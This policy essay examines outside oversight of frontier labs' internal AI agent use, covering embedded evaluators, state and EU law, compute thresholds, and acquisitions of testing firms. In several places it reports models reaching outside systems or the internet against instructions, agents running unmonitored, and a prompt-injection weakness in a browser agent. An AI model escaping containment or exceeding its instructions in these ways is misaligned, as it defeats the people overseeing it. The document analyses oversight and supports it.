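Anthropic has since given six METR staff work computers, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants outside evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions instead of making it public.

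In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. He also points out that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. This objection is hard to answer, because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR after an unwelcome finding, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

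METR's involvement has still brought at least one incident to light, without METR needing any legal authority. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had gained access to real outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth. The company discovered it in August, when gathering material for METR turned up transcripts its search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

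Other labs have also given METR access, at least briefly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. SpaceXAI did not take part.

### OpenAI's pauses and the review before staff use

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as reasons. The company added that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

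OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment for weaknesses. It also said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

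The change most relevant to internal use is a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff. A second review comes before release. If there is no such review, a model can spread from a few researchers to half the company without anyone deciding that it is safe enough for that. A formal review forces someone to make that decision and leaves a record of it.

OpenAI's own staff carry out the review, so it is not external scrutiny. Outsiders also depend on the company for nearly everything they know about the pauses. They could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out on schedule, but they could not independently confirm that training had stopped or that OpenAI had given all its reasons.

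In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation would follow the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, where a company has to set out evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI. It does not specify who would check these safety cases.

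### What three laws require

Three laws require labs to report some information about internal use to an authority: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act, which is supplemented by a code of practice. Under all three, whether the requirements apply to a model depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

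| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue is above $500 million | Much the same companies, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
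| What they report | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries, and critical incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework, serious incidents, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
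| What the public sees | The company's safety framework, and a report on each newly released model | The same | Summaries at most |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

The two state laws are nearly identical on internal use. A company's published framework has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". The regular summaries go only to the state. The company has to publish a report on a particular model only when it releases that model.

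Both states also require incident reports, but California defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's server during testing and hurt nobody might therefore not be reportable. The European code is broader here because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even by a model the company never releases.

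Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. These reports could reveal information that a summary omits, but only if an employee recognises the problem and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

The EU's rules are harder to apply to internal use. The AI Act covers systems a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals suggests that building a model into such a system counts as placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal use of a frontier model in the EU would probably be covered. The Act exempts systems made only for scientific research, but they think this would not exempt a lab using agents to develop its next product. These readings are untested. If a model is used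 only internally, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mostly the company's general framework, without the detailed report it gets on a model for sale.

Most of the leading labs have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act, but can choose another way to show that it does.

The companies' compliance documents leave them discretion over how they govern internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's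 chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document by saying the company needed flexibility. Both documents may still comply with the law, which leaves much of their content to the companies.

### Three gaps, and what has changed since January

Kwon and Casper reviewed these laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three weaknesses. One is that the scope is unclear because neither state defined "extensively". The word clearly covers 2,000 employees using a model every day for a month. But a company could reasonably say that it doesn't cover 40 researchers using the model for a week to prepare training data, even though their work might shape the next model more than everything the 2,000 employees did.

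The laws also assume that a model stays much the same between assessments, as a product does between versions. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, its engineers retrain it a little each day, connect it to new tools and change how it fits into their work. By March it may be able to do things it couldn't do in January. Under the state laws, the company sets its own criteria for when a change is large enough to disclose, so it could judge each of these changes too small. A quarterly summary will follow, but SB 53 lets a company propose a different schedule if it is reasonable.

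Regulators still don't know what to ask about. Internal systems don't attract the complaints, press coverage and testing by researchers that products on sale do. The states receive summaries rather than test results or logs, and have no independent way to check the summaries. The RAISE Act will make large developers register every two years, so New York will know who they are but not which systems they run.

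Most of the progress since January has come from the companies. OpenAI's review before staff use creates a checkpoint that a gradually expanding system lacks. METR's presence at Anthropic lets an outsider compare the company's claims with its records. Both companies have also made promises to Washington or asked for rules. Anthropic, for example, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These measures narrow the gaps at particular companies for as long as those companies choose to continue them. They don't define "extensively" for California officials or give those officials access to the records METR can read.

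### The models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. The disclosure poses a problem for laws that rely on training compute.

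SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. The law covers a company once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model is above it. But the law's duties on internal use apply to the company's "frontier models", which don't include models below the threshold.

Suppose a lab trained model A with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, with better methods, it trains the stronger model B from scratch with 6 × 10^25, and its researchers switch to B for all their work. Read literally, the law requires the lab to report on the internal use of A, which has stopped, but not on the use of B. If the lab had instead made B by training A further, B would be covered, because California adds the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those of the original run. For the same reason, Kaplan's figures settle the legal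 status of the Claude models only if he counted operations as the statute does.

Outsiders also can't work out which Claude models SB 53 covers, because that depends on compute figures that Anthropic normally keeps secret. Anthropic gives compute as an example of the commercially sensitive information it can't publish, and Kaplan's statement shows how unreliable outside estimates have been.

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations still covers Model B, which used 6 × 10^25, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But as methods improve, labs will be able to match B with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a lab could do so with 2 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 7 × 10^24 after two, which is below the EU's threshold.

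From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definitions, including the threshold, need updating, though only the legislature can change them. Lowering the threshold would delay the problem by a few years. A more durable option would be to identify companies by revenue or research spending, then ask them about the models that do their most important internal work, whatever the models' size. Companies would still have to judge which models those were, but they would find it harder to justify excluding their researchers' main tool.

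### Public, confidential and unseen

The public can read the labs' frameworks, Anthropic's risk reports, METR's reviews and the two companies' accounts of their incidents. Some of this material is surprisingly frank. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the disclosures of August 2026, a case in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. But Anthropic's report omits other things entirely. Anthropic asked Claude to review its risk assessment, and The Next Web reports that Claude ranked one fully redacted incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version.

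Cotra (2026), who works with METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no company's public claims, even the frank ones, adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR's November assessment shows how much a lab's redactions can limit what evaluators publish.

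Only state officials see the summaries of internal risk and the incident reports that California receives, and New York will receive its own from 2027. The AI Office gets serious incident reports and the full reports on models for sale in the EU. The US government also runs a voluntary review of models, but Axios reported in August that its details were not public, so it is unclear whether the review covers internal use. All these authorities mainly see what a company has concluded about itself. The six METR staff at Anthropic can check far more of the underlying record than any state official, but they cannot order changes.

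When a lab has no embedded evaluator, nobody outside it sees the ordinary record of how its agents behave. Outsiders don't see what permissions the agents have, which safeguards staff have turned off, or how a model below the legal threshold is changing from week to week. The lab could use its logs to work out how often per thousand tasks agents exceed their instructions, and whether that rate is rising, but none of the three laws requires it to report the rate to anyone.

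## Whether a change of owner reduces outside scrutiny

When xAI's engineers used Claude through Cursor, two outside companies handled traffic from a frontier lab's own coding work. Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, the engineers can run Grok models in it with no outside company involved. But outsiders had already lost much of their view of that work in January, when Anthropic blocked the engineers. The sale removed at most Cursor's view of whatever the engineers still did in its editor, and there is no public sign that Cursor ever used that view to check on xAI.

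In a simple before-and-after comparison, Anthropic's decision would also count as an effect of the deal. It would be fairer to compare what happened with what would probably have happened if the two companies had stayed separate.

### Fewer companies that can compare the labs' models

An independent agent company that offers several labs' models can notice faults that one lab might miss. Suppose its agent runs 10,000 tasks a day on each of three models, and deletes files without permission in five tasks on each of the first two and 40 on the third. The harness is the same for all three, so the third model is probably at fault unless customers give it riskier work. The company can warn its customers and stop offering that model. If the lab that made the model bought the company, the staff could still run the comparison, but they would have a commercial reason to keep the result private.

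Competitors also have a reason to look for faults in each other's products. In 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, showed that Comet, a competing browser with a built-in agent, could follow instructions written on a malicious web page. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several weaknesses that security researchers found in Comet. A purchase doesn't stop this kind of testing as long as the product stays on sale. Outside researchers can attack Grok Build just as they could attack Cursor.

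In 2026, most public accounts of agents exceeding their instructions came from the labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rather than from agent companies. The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents used the internet in ways their instructions forbade. OpenAI also disclosed that Irregular, an independent testing firm, had set up a test wrongly and let agents reach the internet.

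Agent companies mostly see their customers' work, not the labs' internal work. A fault they find in a released model is a useful clue to what the lab's engineers might encounter, but by then the lab may have moved on to a newer model. New companies are also still entering the market, such as Asymptote Labs, a New York start-up whose tools record and block risky actions by coding agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*).

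### Promptfoo and the tests its owner has to pass

Promptfoo makes software for red-teaming, which means attacking an AI application to find its weaknesses. Developers use it to send the application hostile prompts, such as attempts to extract private data, and to grade the responses. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, relied on it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* puts the number of companies at 30-plus. Many of these developers test applications built on OpenAI's models, so when OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, it was buying a tool used to test its own products.

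OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source version while adding the technology to its Frontier platform. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting many companies' models and serving existing customers. Neither announcement gives an end date for these promises, provides a way for outsiders to enforce them, or mentions any separation between the people who design the tests and the people who build OpenAI's models. In fact, the founders looked forward to working "within the model and infrastructure layers".

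Since buying Promptfoo, OpenAI has behaved better than a sceptic might have expected. In June, it began winding down Evals, its own testing product, and told customers to move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). Evals kept tests and results in a dashboard on OpenAI's platform. Promptfoo keeps tests in a file that developers can store with their own code, run on their own machines and use to test another lab's model. Customers who moved therefore depend less on OpenAI's platform. Without the purchase, however, they could have chosen between OpenAI's tool and an independent one.

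A copy of Promptfoo's repository from August 2026 was still under the MIT licence and contained 8,699 commits. Without a count from before the sale, we can't tell from that total whether work has sped up or slowed down.

Common ownership could distort the results even if nobody tampers with the grading. Suppose two labs' models each fail 50 of 1,000 attack prompts. The lab that owns the testing tool sees next month's prompts early and trains its model to resist them, so its model fails only 10 while the other still fails 50. The owner's model would look five times as safe, but both models would still fail 50 of 1,000 prompts that neither lab had seen.

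Open-source code limits this problem, because anyone can inspect how the tool grades responses, and the other lab can study the same prompts once they are public. The risk is greater for anything OpenAI doesn't publish. Customers can also leave. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* notes that the tool still works with models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but predicts that some businesses that use several labs' models will prefer a neutral tester. There is no evidence so far that OpenAI has biased the tests.

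Promptfoo mainly tested applications that its customers were building. Neither announcement suggests that it had examined OpenAI's internal agents, so the purchase made product testing somewhat less independent but probably did not remove an outside check on OpenAI's internal use of agents. If OpenAI's engineers now use Promptfoo on their own agents, internal testing might improve, though outsiders would not see the results.

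### Who else has bought testing companies

Labs have hired at least two other teams that worked on testing. OpenAI hired the Context.ai team to build tools for evaluating models, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts*. Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and about a dozen of its engineers and researchers. It did not acquire the company's assets or intellectual property, according to Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion*, so the deal did not make Anthropic the owner of a test of its own models. Humanloop's customers still lost the people who had built their testing tools.

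Companies other than the labs have bought testing companies too. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed in August 2026 to buy Arize for $915 million. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) says Arize's platform evaluates and monitors AI agents. *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported in early October that the deal had closed. Dynatrace has no frontier model to protect, so Arize's customers still have a tester that is independent of the labs.

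Beacon bought Haize Labs, a red-teaming company, in September. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reports that Beacon will direct Haize's work at 45 software companies. A buyer that isn't a lab can therefore also narrow the range of customers a tester serves. Five deals are too few to tell whether labs are the usual buyers, but they show that a testing company can sell to someone else.

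### Tools that labs keep for themselves

OpenAI closed Neptune's experiment tracker to other customers after buying the company. Neptune stopped adding features, offered tools for exporting data and set March 5, 2026 as the last day of service. Trainy, a start-up that helps AI teams manage their computers, said its customers had panicked about losing years of experiment records. One replacement was Trainy's *Pluto*, an open-source tracker designed to be compatible with Neptune.

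The closure hurt Neptune's customers more than it hurt oversight. Neptune sold OpenAI a tool and had no role in judging how OpenAI used it. Outsiders can learn from the product's public documentation what a lab's researchers are able to measure, but that documentation will be out of date once OpenAI rebuilds the tracker for its own use. On the other hand, OpenAI's chief scientist said in Neptune's announcement that OpenAI wanted the tool to "expand our visibility into how models learn". Better training records could help the lab's safety staff, and outside evaluators too if OpenAI lets them see the records.

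Anthropic's purchase of Stainless had even less to do with scrutiny. Stainless generated software development kits, the ready-made code programmers use to connect their applications to a company's service. According to TensorFeed, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare used it for their official kits, and Anthropic is shutting down the hosted generator. That would bring the closures among the 13 purchases to at least four. AI Central's *Altering the Deal* describes the purchase as removing infrastructure that Anthropic shared with its direct competitors. Losing the generator may be a real loss for competition, but it gave the public no information about how Anthropic ran its agents.

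### What independent agent companies disclose

A sale could increase disclosure if the agent company had been more secretive than its buyer. The best evidence on disclosure comes from Staufer and colleagues, who searched for public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Eight of the items they looked for concerned safety, including sandboxing, internal test results, outside testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, these items made 240 entries, of which 135 (56%) were empty. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on outside testing for 23.

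Labs disclosed more than most other developers. The Index documents outside testing for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than just its model, and all four came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight items. Manus, which Meta tried to buy, had information for one. But companies that train their own models aren't always open. The agent from Moonshot, a Chinese company that trains its own, also had information for only one item.

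Staufer and colleagues give averages by type of agent, not by developer. Safety entries were empty 44% of the time for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for agents that automate business tasks. Disclosure also differed by type within OpenAI, which published a detailed safety report on ChatGPT Agent but little information on the protections built into AgentKit, its set of tools for building business agents. AgentKit customers had to choose their own guardrails. A lab that acquires an agent might publish a detailed safety report on it or disclose little.

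The Index's lead author says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on top. This is a particular weakness for companies that buy their models, because only they can document the harness.

The Index is of limited use for this comparison because it leaves out agents that only write code. Cursor, Devin and Windsurf were candidates but have no entries. It also covers only products on sale, and an empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public, though the company may still have done testing. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered software engineering and also found limited information on safety, but the criteria changed too much between the two editions to show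 a trend. Independent coding-agent companies probably disclose less than Anthropic and OpenAI, but this is unproven.

### When a purchase brings an agent under frontier-AI law

California, New York and the EU place duties on the developers of frontier models. These duties don't apply to an agent company that only buys access to the models, however large it becomes.

Suppose 200 programmers at an agent company use one of Anthropic's models to build their product. If Anthropic bought the company, the same work would change from customer use to internal use. Anthropic would then have to consider that work in its reports to California, provided the model was above the law's computing threshold and the use was extensive. This might add a few lines to a confidential summary for the state, but the public would lose an outside customer that could complain openly, compare the model with others or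 stop buying it.

Engineers who join a lab through an acquisition could qualify for California's whistleblower protections if their new jobs involve the risk of critical incidents, and this might be the more useful change. How much either change matters will depend on how regulators read the laws, and no regulator appears to have applied them to an acquired agent company yet.

### Agents and evaluators already inside the labs

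Labs can use agents privately without buying an agent company. Stix and colleagues expected labs to run their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Amodei, made before any of Anthropic's 2026 purchases, that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's internal code.

A lab can also give outsiders access that an agent company can't, because the lab controls the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 Thinking. The deepest access any tester got was to a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. An agent company that rents GPT-5 has no such version to share.

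Even this kind of testing can come too late. Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. Among other things, they will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them during internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access.

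In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but points out that it does not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. A lab can therefore use a contract to limit the independence of an evaluator it does not own.

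None of these arrangements depends on a purchase. OpenAI would presumably have given Apollo access whether or not it had bought Promptfoo or Neptune, so the new access can't be counted as a benefit of those deals. The privacy of OpenAI's existing agents can't be counted as a drawback of them either.

### The missing before-and-after study

No published study seems to have measured how much outsiders could learn about an agent or tool company before and after a lab bought it, and the available evidence is incomplete. Promptfoo's repository shows that the code stayed public but not whether outside contributors still have the same influence. The Index describes Manus at a single date, and the sale of Manus fell through. Nobody appears to have systematically recorded Cursor's published safety tests, incident reports or access for researchers, either before or after its sale.

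A researcher could build such a record from archived web pages, checking every six months whether the Index's eight safety items were public for each acquired company and for a similar one that stayed independent. Weaknesses that outside researchers reported, and how long the company took to fix them, would also be worth recording. A rise in published incidents after a sale would be hard to interpret, because the agent might have become less reliable or the new owner might be disclosing more.

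### How the effects compare

The table gives rough judgments about the effect of a typical purchase, compared with no purchase.

| Possible effect | Direction for scrutiny | Strength of evidence | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer independent companies compare labs' models | Down | Weak | Small while several remain |
| A lab owns a tool that tests its models | Down | Good that it happens, none yet of biased results | Moderate for products, close to zero for internal use |
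| A lab keeps a tool for itself | Down | Good that it happens, weak that oversight suffers | Small |
| An agent adopts its new owner's disclosure habits | Up | Moderate, but without coding-only agents | Small to moderate, for products only |
| An agent's developers come under frontier-AI law | Up | Weak, since the reading is untested | Small |
| Labs use their own agents in private | None | Strong | The same with or without the deal |

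An acquisition could increase or reduce outside scrutiny of products on sale, depending on the buyer and on how secretive the agent company was. A typical acquisition probably has very little effect on outside scrutiny of risky internal use. That estimate would be less reassuring if one lab bought several testing companies, because customers would then have fewer neutral ones to choose from.

### More tools in fewer hands, and more risky use

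The number of tools a lab owns is a poor guide to how much risky work its agents do. Suppose a lab's agents run 10,000 sessions a day with permission to change its training systems, and outside evaluators can check the records of 1,000 of them. If the lab buys an agent company whose engineers add 300 such sessions, the number that outsiders can't check rises from 9,000 to 9,300. If the lab buys no company but its own agents improve and the sessions triple to 30,000, that number rises to 29,000, assuming evaluators can still check only 1,000.

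A lab can also gain market share without increasing its risky internal use of agents. For example, it could buy a popular code-review tool and keep selling it without connecting it to its training systems. Anyone tracking that risk should therefore count agent sessions by what the agents have permission to do, rather than count acquisitions.

A purchase is most likely to increase risky use when the buyer's own agent is weak. If Cursor gave SpaceX's researchers a capable agent a year before they could have built one, the deal added a year of private use. SpaceXAI stayed out of METR's pilot study, so outsiders currently have little chance of finding out whether that happened.

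## Which AI deals reach merger review

SpaceX needed regulators' approval to buy Cursor, but the deal under which Google hired Windsurf's leaders a year earlier probably needed none. A competition authority can act only on deals the law lets it examine, and it usually has little chance of stopping a deal it learns about after closing. Whether it can examine a deal and whether it hears about it in time depend on the price, the companies' sales and the deal's legal form, which have little to do with how a lab uses AI internally.

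### From filing to court in the United States

The Clayton Act bans the purchase of another company's stock or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" means that an authority has to show that harm is likely, not that it has happened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both enforce the ban.

Market shares are a rough first test. Under 2023 guidelines, which the Trump administration kept when it took office, the agencies presume a merger is harmful if it would give the merged firm more than 30% of a market and raise a standard index of concentration by more than 100 points. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If the segment in which Claude Code has 54% were a properly defined market, Anthropic's purchase of an agent with a 1% share would raise the index by 108 points (2 × 54 × 1) and meet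 both conditions. A lab with 3% that bought an agent with 15% would raise it by only 90. Companies can rebut the presumption, and they usually argue first that the agency has defined the market too narrowly.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large deals to both agencies before closing. The main threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. Above about $535 million, nearly every purchase of a company needs a filing. Between those two figures, a deal needs a filing only if the companies are also large enough. A software start-up with less than about $27 million in assets and less than about $268 million in annual sales would be too small, so a lab could buy it for $500 million without filing.

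Once both companies have filed, they normally have to wait 30 days. Most deals can then close. If the reviewing agency wants to know more, it issues a "second request" for internal documents and data, which can take months to answer. The companies can't close until 30 days after they comply. After that, the agency normally has to persuade a federal judge to block the deal.

The Clayton Act itself has no minimum deal size. The agencies can challenge a purchase that was too small to report, one that has already closed, or one they previously let through. But late challenges are hard to win. The FTC sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years after they closed. It lost in November 2025, when a judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and found that Meta had no monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026. A court would also struggle to separate an agent from a lab's own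 code if the lab had spent three years integrating them.

HSR filings are confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell which of the 13 purchases described earlier were examined unless the companies mention a filing or an agency sues.

### Why hiring a team may need no filing

The filing rules apply to purchases of voting shares, stakes in businesses that are not corporations, or assets. An acquihire can avoid all three. Employees are not assets that a company can sell, and a non-exclusive licence lets the owner keep using the technology and license it to others. But the agencies can treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset.

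Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, is the largest example. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff. Most accounts put the price at about $20 billion, though Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Either sum is more than 100 times the filing threshold. Groq still exists as a company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that Groq may no longer be able to compete as it did before, even if it owns its technology and its former engineers are free to leave Nvidia.

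Under the HSR rules, if companies choose a structure to escape the filing duty, the agencies may ignore the structure and apply the duty to the deal's substance. An email from a buyer's lawyer recommending a licence "so we don't have to file" would be strong evidence of that intent. Intent is much harder to prove if the buyer can show that it wanted the engineers, needed the licence so they could continue their work, and had no use for the rest of the company.

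Even a successful case might lead only to a fine for failing to file. To undo the deal, an agency would also have to show that the deal harmed competition. It could argue that the team and the licence together amounted to assets under the Clayton Act. Or it could use the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, whether or not they involve a purchase.

### What US authorities have done about acquihires

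In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work". According to the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, Ferguson saw no single rule for when such a deal becomes a reportable purchase. He thought the FTC might issue guidance but doubted that formal rulemaking was the best solution.

Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that Ferguson partly blamed the previous administration, whose hostility to acquisitions, he said, had encouraged companies to find other structures. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google's deal with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq both came after the change of administration. Speed is another plausible motive, since a company can hire a team within days. A buyer may also not want a start-up's leases, debts and remaining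 staff.

In February three Democratic senators asked both agencies to investigate these deals and to block or reverse any that broke the law. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites Windsurf, Groq and Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Meta had paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many other customers then left because they saw Scale as effectively part of a competitor. An agent company that sold a large minority stake to a lab could lose customers for the same reason, even if its management stayed.

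According to the letter, the FTC had also investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection and looked informally at Amazon's with Adept, and the Justice Department was examining Google's with Character.AI. Goodwin reported that, as of mid-2026, no US enforcement action against an acquihire had followed. It thought the agencies might consider such a case difficult without evidence of deliberate avoidance.

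The agencies' language has become tougher since January. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said these deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). In September the New York Times reported that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information and was investigating whether the company had structured the Groq deal to avoid review. The newspaper's sources thought a fine was possible but an attempt to unwind the deal unlikely.

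鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, relays a Reuters report that department officials have also asked whether Nvidia later offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. This would be a more conventional antitrust case, because it concerns how Nvidia treats its customers and does not depend on whether a licence counts as an asset.

Two of Groq's former owners sued the company's directors in Delaware, alleging that the directors handed its technology and engineers to Nvidia without holding a shareholder vote or trying to get the best price (Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*). If the lawsuit succeeds, founders and boards may become more reluctant to sell a company this way, even if the merger rules never change.

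### The expanded form that a court struck down

A filing helps only if the agency can learn from it what to look for. The FTC expanded the HSR form in 2024, and companies began using the new version in February 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the new form, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on February 12, 2026. The court agreed that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not adequately justified the new requirements. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and by March companies were again filing on the old form.

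The new form had required companies to explain why they were merging, where their current and planned products competed, and what they sold to each other or to each other's competitors. They also had to provide more internal documents, including some from the person leading work on the deal. The old form requires revenue figures by broad industry category and documents that top executives or directors used to assess the deal's effect on competition.

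When a lab buys an agent company, the most useful lost item is probably the description of supply relationships, from which officials could have learned on the first day that the agent company bought its models from the buyer or the buyer's competitors. The old industry categories can put coding agents and payroll programs under the same software heading. Officials can still find the connection in the executives' documents or by calling customers, but they have 30 days to do so and decide whether to issue a second request. They need the description less for a famous deal like Cursor's than for the purchase of a little-known testing company.

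In March the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments, due in late May, on which parts of the expanded form were worth their cost. Goodwin's mid-year review described the FTC as still considering a new rule that could bring back some of the requirements. Colorado and Washington now also require companies to file with the state for certain deals. This lets more officials see filings but does little to reveal deals that don't require a federal filing.

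### The record on large deals

The agencies have rarely opposed large technology deals recently. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks completed its $25 billion purchase of CyberArk, another security company, without a US challenge. That month the Justice Department also cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photo companies, without conditions, partly because AI image generators now compete with them. Goodwin concludes that large AI and technology deals that secure supplies, infrastructure, distribution or data have drawn few in-depth reviews and no enforcement. SpaceX signed its binding agreement to buy Cursor in June and closed the deal in August, which left little time for a long investigation.

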